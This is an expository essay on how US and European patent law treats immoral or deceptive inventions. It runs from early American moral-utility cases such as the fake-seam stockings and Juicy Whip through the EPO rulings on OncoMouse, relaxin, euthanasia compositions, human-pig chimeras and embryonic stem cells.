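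Judges disagreed more openly about stockings. Better stockings had a seam up the back and small marks beside it where the knitting narrowed to fit the ankle. Cheaper seamless stockings had neither, so manufacturers had long added a false seam. Around 1912, narrower skirts began to show more of the leg, and people could tell from the missing marks that a woman was wearing the cheaper kind. Scott & Williams, which owned a patent on seamless stockings with false marks, sued the Aristo Hosiery Company.

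In 1920, Judge Mayer refused to dismiss *Scott & Williams v. Aristo* at the start. He compared the stockings to law books with imitation gold leaf on their covers, which cost less and bother nobody, and said a customer could sue a shop that lied about the stockings. In the 1924 trial ruling, Judge Learned Hand held the patent void for lack of originality, because a British patent of 1897 had already described false marks on a partly seamless stocking. Hand seemed more amused than shocked by the deceit, and attributed it to the common wish to look richer than one is. The Second Circuit agreed in 1925 that the patent was void, but gave more weight to deception. It held that Congress had not meant to reward people who only made an article "more salable". It also thought producing the marks by known methods took no real invention, so the patent might have failed on that ground alone.

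### Whether refusals reduced gambling or fraud

The patent office had granted all the patents that these courts voided or refused to enforce, so moral utility did little to screen inventions at creation. It mainly helped people accused of copying, who were often in the same business as the patent owner. The defendants in *Lloyd* also had their race-courses in saloons, and could keep them there after the ruling. The defendant in *Rickard* had sprayed tobacco with caustic soda to produce false spots, and could still do so after winning the case.

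Both kinds of deception were common even without the patents. In 1885, thirteen years before the office granted the spotting patent, a trade journal described tobacco dealers using acid to make spots. By 1924, both sides in the stocking case agreed that seamless stockings would not sell without false marks. Aristo's business depended on machines that added these marks, so the ruling saved it. Ending one owner's control let copiers into the market, as with the surveillance tool in the earlier example.

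Patent refusals may still have discouraged some inventors from designing gambling machines or new frauds, but these decisions don't show that they did. Spiel reports that almost every form of gambling was illegal in the United States by 1910, and that governments allowed it again during the Great Depression to stimulate the economy. Changes in criminal law would explain any fall in gambling over those years much better than a handful of patent rulings. New gambling devices also kept reaching the courts long after *Lloyd*.

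### The retreat after 1952

Congress rewrote the Patent Act in 1952 but kept the phrase "new and useful" without defining it. The Supreme Court considered the phrase in *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), which concerned a process for making a steroid with no established use. The Court required a specific, substantial benefit to the public, and said it could not accept a reading of Story that would allow a patent on anything that was not positively harmful. In *Patent First, Ask Questions Later* (2003), the law professor Margo Bagley treats this as evidence against moral utility. But the Court rejected Story's low bar for ordinary usefulness without deciding whether a harmful invention could be useful.

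Two drug cases did more damage to the doctrine. *Monsters at the Patent Office* (Smith, 2003) describes how the patent office refused to patent the active ingredient in Monase, a drug its maker had withdrawn after reports of blood disease and deaths. The office also rejected a mouthwash containing twice the amount of an antiseptic that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed. An appeals court reversed the first decision in 1969 and the second in 1975. The court reasoned that a drug with dangerous side effects can still be useful to doctors and patients, and that Congress had made other agencies responsible for safety.

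The patent office's own appeals board reached a similar conclusion about gambling in *Ex parte Murphy* (1977). An examiner had rejected a slot machine as immoral. The legal treatise chapter *Immoral or Deceptive Inventions* quotes the board's reply that the office should not be the agency that "seeks to enforce a standard of morality with respect to gambling". The board went further than *Fuller* by accepting an invention whose only use was gambling. In 1988 a Texas court likewise upheld a patent on a radar detector, which helps drivers avoid speed traps. The court held that inventors of the detectors were entitled to protection unless legislators banned the devices or excluded them from patents.

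Spiel links the doctrine's decline to the growing acceptance of gambling. That helps explain *Murphy*, but the drug cases did not involve gambling. By then federal agencies also regulated many of the harms that earlier judges had tried to address through patents, which made it easier for courts to leave them to others.

In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court considered whether Ananda Chakrabarty could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. The patent office argued that living things did not qualify for patents unless Congress said so. Opponents warned that genetic research could spread disease, reduce genetic diversity and devalue human life. The Court called these warnings a "gruesome parade of horribles" and said it lacked the competence to judge them. It held that Congress had meant patents to cover "anything under the sun that is made by man", including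 the bacterium.

The Court also doubted that refusing patents would end the research, since scientists had already done a great deal of it without knowing whether they could patent the results. It compared such a refusal to King Canute ordering back the tide. In its view, a decision on patents might determine only whether research was "accelerated by the hope of reward or slowed by want of incentives". Slowing dangerous research could still be useful, especially if it gave regulators time to prepare, but the Court left that judgement to Congress.

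### *Juicy Whip* and the juice dispenser

The case that all but ended moral utility was about a drinks machine. Some dispensers show ready-mixed juice in a transparent bowl, which tempts customers, but the shop has to keep the bowl clean. Others mix syrup and water only when someone orders. Juicy Whip patented a machine that mixed each drink to order but displayed a bowl of imitation juice on top, so that customers thought their drink came from the bowl.

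Juicy Whip sued a competitor, Orange Bang, for copying the machine. The trial court held the patent invalid because the machine increased sales by creating an illusion. Juicy Whip had argued that the bowl gave customers an accurate idea of the drink and spared shops the cleaning, but the court thought these benefits depended on the deception.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, reversed the decision in *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999). According to the extracts on Bill Goodwine's Wiki, the court held that an invention needs only "some identifiable benefit", and that making one product look like another can be a benefit in itself. Cubic zirconia, for example, imitates diamond, and the patent office had granted patents on flooring that looks like wood, imitation hamburger and a way to put fake grill marks on food.

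The court also held that the usefulness requirement did not make the patent office or the courts "arbiters of deceptive trade practices". The Federal Trade Commission and the FDA already protected consumers from fraud in food sales. Congress could bar patents on deceptive inventions, as it had done for atomic weapons. Until it did, judges could not call inventions useless "simply because they have the capacity to fool some members of the public".

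Spiel objects that the court confused two kinds of imitation. People who buy cubic zirconia usually know what they are getting and may fool their friends later, whereas Juicy Whip's machine misled customers while they were deciding what to buy. Spiel also argues that patent examiners can judge deception, and wants Congress to bar patents on inventions whose only use is to deceive. Some senior examiners Spiel spoke to in 2016 had never heard of moral utility but doubted that a competent colleague would grant such a patent.

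The distinction is sound, although this machine was a weak example of fraud. The customer still got a freshly mixed drink, and the shop saved some cleaning. Spiel's rule would therefore work better against something like the tobacco spray, which offered buyers nothing. Even then, voiding the patent would not protect buyers, but a consumer agency could order the seller to stop. Juicy Whip's patent remained valuable. In a 2004 opinion by Judge Lourie, the Federal Circuit gave the company another chance to prove that copying had cost it profits. A 2005 correction to that opinion confirmed that, if it failed, the company would keep the royalty damages it had already won.

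Smith thinks *Juicy Whip* left some room for moral utility, because the court ruled only on deception and said the principle "has not been applied broadly in recent years". Bagley considers the doctrine dead. The patent office's instructions to examiners support Bagley. *Morality*, a note in the *California Law Review*, reports that the examiners' manual, which cites *Juicy Whip*, bars examiners from rejecting an invention for lack of utility on the ground that it is frivolous, fraudulent or against public policy. However, the note also found that the office's website still listed inventions "offensive to public morality" as unpatentable.

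### Atomic weapons and human organisms

Congress began writing its own exclusions long before *Juicy Whip*. It restricted patents on atomic weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and rewrote the rule in 1954. Under the current version, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody can patent an invention "useful solely" for using special nuclear material or atomic energy in an atomic weapon. Congress also revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners fair compensation.

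The words "useful solely" leave most dual-use technology, which has both acceptable and harmful uses, patentable. If an engineer invents a switch that works only inside an atomic bomb, the patent office must refuse a patent. If the switch also works in a hospital scanner, the engineer can get a patent, but a separate clause removes the owner's rights "to the extent" that someone uses the switch in an atomic weapon, so the owner could sue a rival scanner company but not a bomb factory.

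This rule is much easier to apply than Story's because an examiner has to work out what the switch can do, which is a technical question, but not whether atomic weapons are immoral. Under *Fuller*, too, one acceptable use was enough to save an invention, but judges had to decide which uses were acceptable, whereas Congress had already decided which use was unacceptable when it wrote the atomic rule.

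The rule's clarity comes with a very narrow scope. Most dangerous technologies have at least one harmless use, and inventors have every reason to mention it. A "useful solely" rule would not bar the street camera that estimates ethnicity if the camera could also help to find missing people. A general moral test could bar it, but an examiner would have to weigh the benefit of finding missing people against the harm to the minority under surveillance. The court in *Fuller* thought judges could not make this kind of comparison reliably.

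The atomic rule also removed private rights over weapons, which ensured that no patent owner could obstruct the US government's own work on bombs. It was never meant to stop people from making them. Inventors must also report within 180 days anything useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, unless they describe it in a patent application by then. The patent office must give the nuclear authorities access to relevant applications, which the authorities generally keep confidential. These duties are separate from wartime secrecy orders and help the government learn of inventions early, which refusing patents alone would not do.

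The America Invents Act added the exclusion for human organisms in 2011. It bars any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism", whatever the organism's intended use, even treating a deadly disease. An examiner therefore has to decide what counts as a human organism, a term Congress did not define, but does not have to predict anyone's behaviour. Deciding is hardest when a creature is only partly human, and one inventor had already applied for a patent on such a creature.

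### The application for a human-animal chimera

Stuart Newman, a cell biologist, and Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against patents on life, sought a patent on chimeras, embryos that combine human cells with those of animals such as mice, pigs, baboons or chimpanzees. Newman and Rifkin had not made any chimeras and did not want anyone else to. They could still apply because American law requires an inventor only to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to build it.

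They stood to gain whether the patent office granted or refused the application. A patent would have let them block other people's chimeras until it expired, much as Szilard had hoped to control chain reactions. A refusal would have given them an official statement that some living things were too human to patent. Either result would also have started the public debate they wanted.

The patent office responded on the day the application became public in April 1998. Ho quotes its statement that human-animal chimeras "could, under certain circumstances, not be patentable" because they would fail the "public policy and morality aspects" of utility. The statement relied on Story's words from 1817, even though the office's own board had declined in *Murphy* to judge the morality of gambling. Bruce Lehman, the head of the office, promised "no patents on monsters, at least not while I'm commissioner".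 Bagley notes that the office had already granted patents on chimeras that combined different animals.

But the office rejected the application in 1999 on grounds other than moral utility. It argued that the claims were broad enough to include a human being, and that Congress had not intended patents to cover humans. It also found technical faults, including an inadequate description. The office had announced in 1987 that it would not allow claims to human beings, because the Constitution prohibited property rights in them. Critics assumed that it meant the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and replied that a right to exclude others is not ownership. The office did not repeat the constitutional argument in its 1999 rejection.

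Ho also considers its replacement weak. In *Chakrabarty* the Supreme Court had refused to exclude inventions just because Congress had not foreseen them, and the patent office conceded that humans were not among the exclusions the Court had recognised. By 2001 the office was saying publicly that it had no basis to deny a patent if an application met the requirements of the statute. Yet it was still rejecting the chimera application when Bagley wrote in 2003. It had no moral test that the courts would support, and Congress did not give it a specific rule until the 2011 exclusion.

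### Bagley's case against "patent first"

Bagley argues that the American approach, which she calls "patent first, ask questions later", has the order wrong. The patent office grants a controversial patent, people object, and Congress only then considers whether such patents should exist. Bagley compares this to executing people and then asking whether they were guilty, though she admits that the comparison is imperfect.

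One of her examples is a patent on methods of cloning mammals, which the patent office granted to the University of Missouri in 2001. The claims did not exclude humans. The federal government refused to fund research on human cloning, yet its patents offered private investors a reward for the same work. Legislators proposed bans on cloning research and on cloning patents, but none had become law by 2003.

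Bagley thinks Congress misunderstood the system, which would weaken the defense that Congress chose it, either deliberately or by leaving it alone. The patent office had said that it would refuse patents on humans and on some immoral inventions, and members of Congress repeated these assurances when they argued against a ban on human-cloning patents. If the office had no power to keep its promises, legislators were relying on a safeguard that did not exist. In practice, scientists and their lawyers set the limits of patent law by choosing what to claim.

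Bagley also argues that late decisions are harder to make. Once a patent exists, its owner may demand compensation for losing it, other people may have signed contracts that depend on it, and patients may be hoping for a cure. The atomic rule supports her point about compensation, since Congress had to promise payment for the patents it revoked. In 2011 Congress avoided the problem by leaving existing patents in force.

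Reviving Story's doctrine would not satisfy Bagley, because almost any controversial biotechnology might help cure a disease and so pass a test that requires only one good use. She wants Congress to set the limits in advance, but recognises that specific exclusions would miss inventions nobody has imagined yet, while a general exclusion would return the moral decision to examiners and judges.

Bagley's argument about funding is less convincing. A government can decline to pay for research without wanting to prevent it, and a patent is worth nothing unless somebody wants the invention. It is also unclear how much refusing a patent would achieve, and she acknowledges the objection that a refusal does not stop the research people are worried about. Her strongest point is about who decides, because it holds even if a refusal has no effect on research.

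### Ethical review by the patent office

*Morality* proposes a more general remedy. It calls on Congress to create an explicit process for challenging patents on moral grounds at the patent office, so that the outcome would depend less on a particular judge's feelings. The note opens with a 2018 study that found the German chemical company BASF had registered almost half of all patents associated with genes from marine species.

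That example shows how broad "moral" review could become. A gene from a deep-sea worm is not dangerous, and the complaint is that one company controls too much of a shared resource. A reviewer who looked at each patent separately might find nothing wrong. Competition law or a benefit-sharing treaty would address the concentration more directly, and the note describes United Nations negotiations over marine genetic resources.

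Opponents of moral review doubt that patent examiners are the right people to do it and would leave each product to the agency that regulates it. The patent scholar Robert Merges, whom Bagley cites, would grant patents on new technology and regulate particular applications afterwards. Examiners could consult ethicists, but ethicists would still have to guess how people will use an invention. If examiners reviewed only challenged patents instead of every application, a smaller share of refusals would be mistakes, because people would mostly challenge inventions that worried them.

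Changing morals are a harder problem for any reviewer. Courts voided gambling patents for decades, and then the patent office decided that gambling was not its concern. *Immoral or Deceptive Inventions* uses the tobacco and stocking cases to make the same point, that moral judgements are often personal and follow shifting community standards. A patent granted by mistake eventually expires, but a mistaken exclusion is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal the exclusion once attitudes change, but by then the invention is usually no longer new, so an inventor who has already lost cannot apply again.

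The remaining objection is that unelected officials should not make moral decisions for the country. Bagley largely agrees and so wants Congress to act, and the judges in *Chakrabarty* and *Juicy Whip* also deferred to Congress. Bagley and the judges disagree about what should happen until Congress acts, which can take a long time. Congress excluded human organisms from patenting thirteen years after the chimera application was publicized, and by then a patent filed in 1998 would have used up most of its twenty-year term.

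## Europe's exclusion of inventions against ordre public or morality

Europe put a moral rule in its patent treaty, the European Patent Convention, rather than leaving this question to its courts. The Convention lets an inventor file one application with the European Patent Office (EPO) and obtain patents in whichever member countries they choose. An examining division decides whether to grant the patent. Outsiders can then oppose it before an opposition division, and the losing side can go to a board of appeal.

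### The rule and how examiners apply it

The current wording of Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, quoted in the European Patent Office's *Human-pig chimeras/UNIVERSITY OF MINNESOTA* (2024), bars patents on inventions whose "commercial exploitation" would breach ordre public or morality. Exploitation does not breach either standard "merely because it is prohibited by law or regulation in some or all" member countries. TRIPS permits countries to have such an exclusion but does not require it, whereas Article 53(a) binds the European Patent Office.

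*On value-laden patents* (Acosta, 2024) describes an example from Spain, where the national office largely follows EPO practice. A device for derailing trains troubled two Spanish examiners. The applicant called it a security system for stations. If terrorists attacked a train or its brakes failed, the device would derail the train before it could crash into the station.

An examiner first identifies the commercial exploitation, which here means rail companies installing the device and using it on runaway trains. The examiner does not consider how the inventor developed the device or any offence that the patent itself might cause.

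The examiner then considers ordre public and morality separately. Ordre public covers the environment as well as physical safety, according to the European Patent Office's *Plant cells/PLANT GENETIC SYSTEMS* (1995), which ties morality to norms "deeply rooted in a particular culture", here European culture. If passengers might die in a derailment, their safety is a matter of ordre public, while whether it is right to sacrifice them to save a crowd in the station is a question of morality.

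National law does not settle whether an invention is contrary to ordre public or morality. If Spain banned a device and France allowed it, the examiner could not refuse the patent just because of the Spanish ban or grant it just because French law allowed the device.

Finally, the examiner checks whether the invention has an acceptable use. *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, gives anti-personnel mines as an obvious example of an invention that fails this test. The derailment device could save a station full of people, and the Spanish examiners felt they had to grant the patent.

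### OncoMouse and the balancing test

In June 1985, Harvard applied to patent a way of making animals prone to cancer. According to the European Patent Office's *T 0315/03 (Transgenic animals/HARVARD)* (2004), the method inserted an activated oncogene, a gene that promotes tumours, into an embryo of no more than eight cells. The animal became known as the OncoMouse, but the claims covered all non-human mammals.

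Examiners refused the application in July 1989, mainly because they thought the Convention did not allow patents on animals at all. The European Patent Office's *Grant of European patent No. 0 169 672 (Onco-mouse/Harvard)* (1992) reports that a board of appeal overturned the refusal in October 1990. The board held that the Convention excluded only certain categories of animals. It also told the examiners to apply what became known as the balancing test, weighing the animals' suffering and the risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to humanity.

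The examiners considered the benefit large because cancer kills many people and the mice could help researchers develop treatments. Harvard said laboratories would need fewer of these mice than ordinary animals, and a review article helped persuade the examiners that cancer research required animal tests. They considered the environmental risk small because trained staff would keep the mice in laboratories, so the altered genes could escape only through deliberate misuse or gross ignorance. The examiners decided the benefits outweighed the harms and granted the patent in April 1992.

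They give no figures for any of this, and the argument about suffering overlooks that using fewer mice per experiment won't reduce the total if laboratories run enough additional experiments. If each experiment needs 40 mice instead of 100, but laboratories run three times as many experiments, they will use 20% more mice.

Animal-welfare groups and others opposed the patent. The opposition division accepted claims to animals used for testing but rejected a claim that would have covered other animals too, according to the European Patent Office's *Onco-mouse/HARVARD* (2003). By then the Convention's rules included a test for genetically modified animals, now Rule 28(1)(d), which bars a patent if the modification is likely to make animals suffer without substantial medical benefit to people or animals. The Office's guidelines, in *List of exceptions (Rule 28)*, require the suffering and the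 benefit to correspond for the animals claimed, so evidence that mice with cancer help medicine does not justify a claim to squirrels with cancer.

In July 2004, a board of appeal rejected Harvard's claims to rodents in general but allowed its claims to mice (European Patent Office, 2004). That was nineteen years after Harvard applied, so the patent's twenty-year term had less than a year left. For most of that time, nobody could be sure which animals the patent would cover.

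### Relaxin and the abhorrence test

In 1991, the Howard Florey Institute obtained a European patent on DNA that encodes relaxin, a human hormone. Its researchers had copied the genetic message from tissue taken from pregnant women. Green members of the European Parliament opposed the patent, arguing that the institute had exploited pregnancy for profit, that patents on human genes amounted to slavery and the sale of women in pieces, and that nobody should be able to patent human life.

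The opposition division rejected these arguments in December 1994. The European Patent Office's *RELAXIN* (1995) records the institute's statement that the women had agreed to donate tissue during operations they needed anyway. A patent on the DNA gave the institute no rights over any woman, and manufacturers could make the hormone in single-celled organisms without using more human tissue. The division also described DNA as a chemical substance, not life.

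The division used the abhorrence test from the EPO's guidelines, under which an invention is excluded if the public would probably find it "so abhorrent that the grant of patent rights would be inconceivable". It interpreted the test as requiring an overwhelming consensus. The European Parliament had voted to prohibit patents on human genes, but the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, wanted to allow patents on isolated genes. The division took this disagreement as evidence that no consensus existed.

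Under this test, an invention that half of Europe considers immoral can be patented because the other half does not. The Greens asked the EPO to hold a referendum, but the division answered that opponents must supply their own evidence. It added that requiring public approval could greatly reduce the number of patents, since some part of the public might object to patents in many fields. In *T 0272/95 (Relaxin/HOWARD FLOREY INSTITUTE)* (2002), an EPO board of appeal also found no breach of ordre public or morality.

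### Plant Genetic Systems and proof of harm

Greenpeace cited two opinion surveys when it opposed a patent on crops that the company Plant Genetic Systems had engineered to survive certain weedkillers. In one, 82% of Swedish farmers opposed genetic engineering, and in the other, 69% of people polled in Switzerland opposed patents on plants and animals. The European Patent Office's board of appeal considered neither decisive in its 1995 ruling, T 356/93. It reasoned that poll results can change quickly and depend on the wording of the question, and that farmers have their own interests. A useful poll would have to ask about the particular invention, and the board thought this was hardly feasible.

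The board ruled out polls as proof of European norms and relied on its own reasoning. It found genetic engineering no more immoral than traditional breeding, because both try to improve plants by giving them new genetic material. Sigrid Sterckx and Julian Cockbain, whom Acosta cites, object that the EPO's definition of morality reduces ethics to sociology, because it is based on what people believe rather than what is right. The board also gave little weight to surveys, which sociologists would normally use to study those beliefs.

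Greenpeace also warned that the crops could become weeds, pass their resistance to other plants and damage ecosystems. The company admitted that this might happen to some extent. But the board required an environmental threat to be "sufficiently substantiated" by the time the EPO decided, and it found that Greenpeace's documents showed only possible hazards. One of the papers described the risk of damage from engineered organisms as small but the potential damage as large.

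This standard gives little weight to risks of unlikely but severe harm. A 2% chance of €1 billion in damage has an expected cost of €20 million, but an opponent could not honestly say that the damage was likely.

The board left such risks to regulators, who can demand tests that a patent office rarely sees. Most countries developing these crops already required approval before even small field trials. If regulators later banned the crops, the patent would not allow anyone to grow them. Greenpeace's evidence included a complaint that regulation was inadequate, but the board replied that gaps in regulation did not give the EPO authority to fill them. The company lost its broad claims to plants, but only because the Convention separately excludes plant varieties.

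### An injection for killing animals

Michigan State University had a patent on an injection that vets could use to put animals down. It combined an anaesthetic with a malaria drug that is toxic to the heart in large doses. With an existing product, a dog's heart could keep beating visibly for many minutes, which was unpleasant for its owner to watch. A group of sixteen people, including several doctors, opposed the patent because they feared the injection could also be used on humans. A member of the German parliament filed a separate opposition.

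The opposition division agreed in 2000 that the claims could extend to killing people. It let the university keep the patent after the university changed "mammal" to "lower mammal" in three claims and made similar changes to the description. The main claim, which covered the mixture itself, stayed the same and did not limit who or what could receive the injection.

In T 866/01, a board of appeal upheld an amended patent on euthanasia compositions. The European Patent Office's *Euthanasia Compositions/MICHIGAN STATE UNIV* (2005) explains that Article 53(a) concerns an invention's avowed use, meaning the normal use indicated in the patent. The avowed use in this case was the humane killing of animals by trained people. If the avowed use is acceptable, the possibility of another use does not justify refusing the patent, even if that other use is a serious crime.

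The university pointed out that almost any chemical can kill at a high enough dose, so a rule against patenting anything that could be misused would exclude many useful products. It also cited an earlier EPO ruling's example of an improved copying machine that could reproduce the security strips in banknotes. The machine was still patentable because it had many acceptable uses. Wernick expects most surveillance inventions to be patentable for the same reason.

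Under the EPO's guidelines, biotechnology examiners should now consider a possible immoral use only if the application discusses or at least suggests it. This gives applicants a reason to leave harmful uses out, much as the tobacco growers in *Rickard v. Du Bon* removed their references to imitating expensive leaves. Examiners are more likely to catch careless or unusually candid applicants than those who hide what they intend.

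### When the tests disagree

Suppose a company engineers mice to develop painful skin tumours so that it can test a cosmetic. Many people would object but others would tolerate it, so the abhorrence test would probably allow the patent. But the balancing test would probably rule it out, because the mice would suffer badly for a small benefit.

Plant Genetic Systems was partly a dispute over which test to use. The opposition division had applied the abhorrence test and declined to weigh harms against benefits. Greenpeace wanted the balancing test because it saw no clear benefit in crops that might increase the use of weedkiller. The board called balancing "just one possible way" to apply Article 53(a), perhaps useful when there is actual harm, as there was to Harvard's mice. Because Greenpeace had not proved actual harm, the board did not weigh the risks against the benefits.

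The tests can also conflict in the other direction. The University of Minnesota wanted to grow pigs with human blood vessels and blood for use in medicine. Its method disabled a gene that pig embryos need to make blood vessels and blood, then added human stem cells to make them instead. The examiners found the balancing test favoured the invention but still refused the patent on ethical grounds in 2022.

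A board of appeal agreed with the refusal in September 2024. The claims did not rule out that human cells could reach the animal's brain, eggs or sperm and give it human or human-like capabilities. The board held that this would offend human dignity, a value it drew from human rights law and European rules on biotechnology. Mondaq's *EPO Board of Appeal comments on the scope of the morality exclusion* reports that no medical benefit could outweigh such an offence. Like public abhorrence, which is a separate test, human dignity can bar a patent on an invention whose benefits outweigh its harms.

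The ruling is hard to reconcile with the earlier demand for proof, under which Greenpeace lost because it could show only possible harm. The university's claims were refused because they left a harmful result possible, even though the university cited experiments in which donor cells had stayed out of the brain and suggested altering the human cells further to keep them out. IPKat's *Board of Appeal finds that human/pig chimeras are a risk* (2025) likewise attributes the refusal to the breadth of the claims.

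The ruling is easier to reconcile with the euthanasia case. Someone would have to choose to use the animal injection on a person, but human cells might reach a pig's brain even if a laboratory followed the patent's instructions exactly.

### How often examiners use the exclusion

Moral refusals appear to be rare. The European Patent Office's opposition division wrote in the Relaxin decision that people had "only very seldom" invoked Article 53(a), and the Office's guidelines reserve it for "rare and extreme cases". Thirty years after that decision, Acosta still describes moral refusals as few.

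In the five disputes described here, the moral objection defeated only the human-pig application outright. It failed completely against the relaxin gene and the weedkiller-resistant crops, while Harvard and Michigan State kept narrower patents. These well-known disputes are not a representative sample, but they show that a count of refusals would miss some of the exclusion's effects, such as narrower patents. Such a count would also miss inventors who never applied because they expected to lose.

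### Proposals to widen the exclusion

Acosta wants patent offices to apply moral limits more readily. Defenders of the narrow approach usually argue that a patent grants only a right to exclude others, so granting one is not a decision about use. Acosta replies that inventors can ordinarily use an invention without waiting for permission, and that applications have to show an industrial use, so examiners have some idea of what people will do with the invention. This is a fair answer to the claim that patents are morally neutral. But because inventors ordinarily don't need permission, refusing a patent would not stop the use.

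Acosta proposes ethics committees inside patent offices, possibly including members of the public as well as bioethicists. They could advise examiners or help them assess troubling inventions. Scientific journals normally publish animal experiments only if an ethics committee has approved them, whereas the EPO disregards suffering caused while an invention is being developed. A patent office could fairly easily ask for the same approval, because the experiments have already happened and it would not have to predict anything.

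The legal scholar Justine Pila is more concerned with the burden of proof. In a 2020 passage that Acosta quotes, Pila objects that opponents must present "conclusive evidence" that an invention's risks outweigh its benefits. Pila would give the public a larger role, broaden the assessment of moral and policy effects, and let a patent office take a precautionary approach to risk, acting before harm is certain. Another legal scholar, Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan, has proposed asking whether an invention is "helpful and not harmful".

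A precautionary approach would help opponents like Greenpeace, who can show that a danger is plausible but not that it is likely. But as the board in Plant Genetic Systems observed, drug companies usually obtain patents using laboratory or animal results, before they have any data from patients. A patent office that demanded proof of safety at that stage would have to refuse many good medicines. If it waited for the trials, much of the patent term could pass before applicants knew whether they would get a patent.

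The evidence would also come mostly from applicants, who want the patent. Harvard claimed that its mice would reduce animal testing, and the examiners had little means of checking. A test that requires an invention to be helpful and not harmful would have the same problem. Read literally, it would also exclude the OncoMouse, which was designed to get cancer. If it allowed harm that the benefits outweighed, it would be much the same as the balancing test.

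Some opponents of moral review also doubt that a patent office has the right expertise. Raymond Spier, whom Acosta cites, finds it odd for a secular part of government administration to rule on morality. An ethics committee would partly meet this objection, because its members could spot weak moral arguments and question an applicant's euphemisms, but they would be no better than examiners at predicting how an invention will be used. A hospital committee has an easier task, since it reviews a particular experiment by known researchers and can stop it.

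A committee could have asked how many passengers the train derailment device would kill and how many people in the station it would save. The answers depend on the speed of the train, the layout of the station and the size of the crowd, which a patent application cannot specify. A rail safety authority could ask the same questions at each station and forbid the device wherever it would kill more people than it saved.

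## Europe's specific bans on patenting human cloning and embryo use

The Spanish examiners had only a general clause to apply to the derailment device, so they had to work out what the clause required. For biotechnology, European legislators decided some cases in advance by listing inventions that nobody can patent. The list is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/44/EC on the legal protection of biotechnological inventions* (1998), known as the Biotechnology Directive.

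### How the list came about

The European Commission wanted common rules because differences between national patent laws could hinder trade. The European Parliament rejected the Commission's first proposal on 1 March 1995, according to CORDIS's *Parliament rejects proposed Directive on legal protection of biotechnological inventions*. Times Higher Education's *Euro-vote against gene patents* (1995) reports that the vote followed seven years of deliberation and that the rejected text would have given some ethical considerations the force of law. The biotechnology industry had resisted these provisions because its Japanese and American competitors faced no such restraints. But the Parliament wanted stronger ethical safeguards, as The Pharma Letter's *EU to redraft biotech patent directive* explains, and the Commission agreed to try again.

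The 1998 version kept a general clause almost identical to Article 53(a) and added four specific exclusions in Article 6(2):

- processes for cloning human beings
- processes that change the human germ line, meaning the genes that people pass on to their children
- "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes"
- genetic changes likely to make animals suffer without substantial medical benefit to people or animals, and the animals that result

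The legislators explained in the preamble that the list was a non-exhaustive guide for courts and patent offices. They also wrote that there was a consensus in the European Community against cloning people and altering the human germ line. They claimed no such consensus about embryos, and the Court of Justice of the European Union later interpreted the embryo exclusion twice.

The EPO is not part of the European Union, so the directive did not bind it directly. In June 1999 its Administrative Council, which represents the member countries, copied the list into the EPO's own rules, where it is now Rule 28(1).

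A listed exclusion narrows the question an examiner must answer. Suppose a treatment for Parkinson's disease would help a million patients, but making it requires destroying a few embryos. An examiner applying the balancing test could weigh the patients against the embryos. An examiner applying the abhorrence test could grant the patent because Europeans disagree about embryo research. With the list, the examiner asks only whether the invention uses human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes. If it does, the benefit to patients is irrelevant, because the legislators have already decided. The animal exclusion is different because applying it requires comparing the animals' suffering with the medical benefit.

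### WARF's stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can multiply for long periods and turn into almost any tissue in the body. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) applied for a European patent on cultures of these cells from primates, including humans. The claimed cells had to keep multiplying for more than a year while keeping normal chromosomes and the ability to form different tissues. WARF described its inventor as the first person to isolate and grow human embryonic stem cells. The application described only one way to obtain the human cells, which was to extract them from an early embryo, destroying it.

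EPO examiners refused the application in 2004. The case went to the Enlarged Board of Appeal, which rules on important points of law for the EPO, and hundreds of people sent in comments. The Board had to decide whether the embryo exclusion covered a product that nobody could make without destroying embryos when the application was filed, even though the claim did not mention that step.

The European Patent Office's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 25 November 2008* (2009) records WARF's argument that doctors use "embryo" only from the fourteenth day, and that its method used younger ones. The Board replied that German and British laws had already defined the word, so the European legislators presumably knew they could define it too. It added that a narrow meaning would undermine their aim of protecting human dignity. WARF also argued that taking a cell to begin pioneering research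 was not an industrial or commercial act. The Board held that making a product is an ordinary way to exploit it commercially, even if the maker intends it for research.

WARF also argued that it had claimed cells, not the use of embryos. The rule excludes certain "inventions" and does not mention claims, so the Board considered everything in the application about how to carry out the invention. Nobody could use the cells without first making them, and the only method described destroyed embryos. If the Board had considered only the claim, any applicant could have avoided the exclusion by not mentioning embryos in the claim.

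The Board rejected the claims and held that it had "no room for manoeuvre" to weigh the benefits to humanity. It added that a harmless method discovered after the filing date could not make an application patentable, partly because allowing this might harm whoever discovered the method. Sterckx and Cockbain (2010), who elsewhere criticise the EPO's definition of morality, agree that the Board had to reject the claims.

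Applicants could still patent human stem cells if a method that spared embryos was available when they applied. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, cells from fetuses and from people after birth are also patentable in principle. Culture media and equipment designed for embryonic cells are patentable in principle too, because making them does not normally require an embryo.

### Brüstle's nerve cells

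Oliver Brüstle, a German researcher, held a national patent on immature nerve cells and on ways to produce them from embryonic stem cells. Doctors hoped to transplant such cells into people with Parkinson's disease and other neurological disorders. These cells exist almost only in the developing brain. Taking them from embryonic brains raised ethical problems and could not supply enough patients, whereas Brüstle's method could potentially provide an almost unlimited supply.

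Greenpeace challenged the patent, and Germany's Federal Patent Court held it invalid where it covered cells made from human embryonic stem cells. On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what counted as a human embryo, whether the exclusion covered scientific research, and whether it applied when the embryo had been destroyed beforehand.

In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union defined an embryo broadly, to include any human egg from the moment it was fertilised. The definition also included unfertilised eggs that had received the nucleus of a mature human cell (a cloning technique) or that scientists had stimulated to divide. The Court wanted one definition for the whole EU because inventors could otherwise seek patents in the countries with the narrowest definition. It left the German court to decide whether a stem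 cell taken from an embryo was itself an embryo.

The Court then held that the exclusion covered research, since a patent implies commercial use. It also agreed with the Enlarged Board that an applicant could not avoid the exclusion by omitting the embryo's destruction from the claims.

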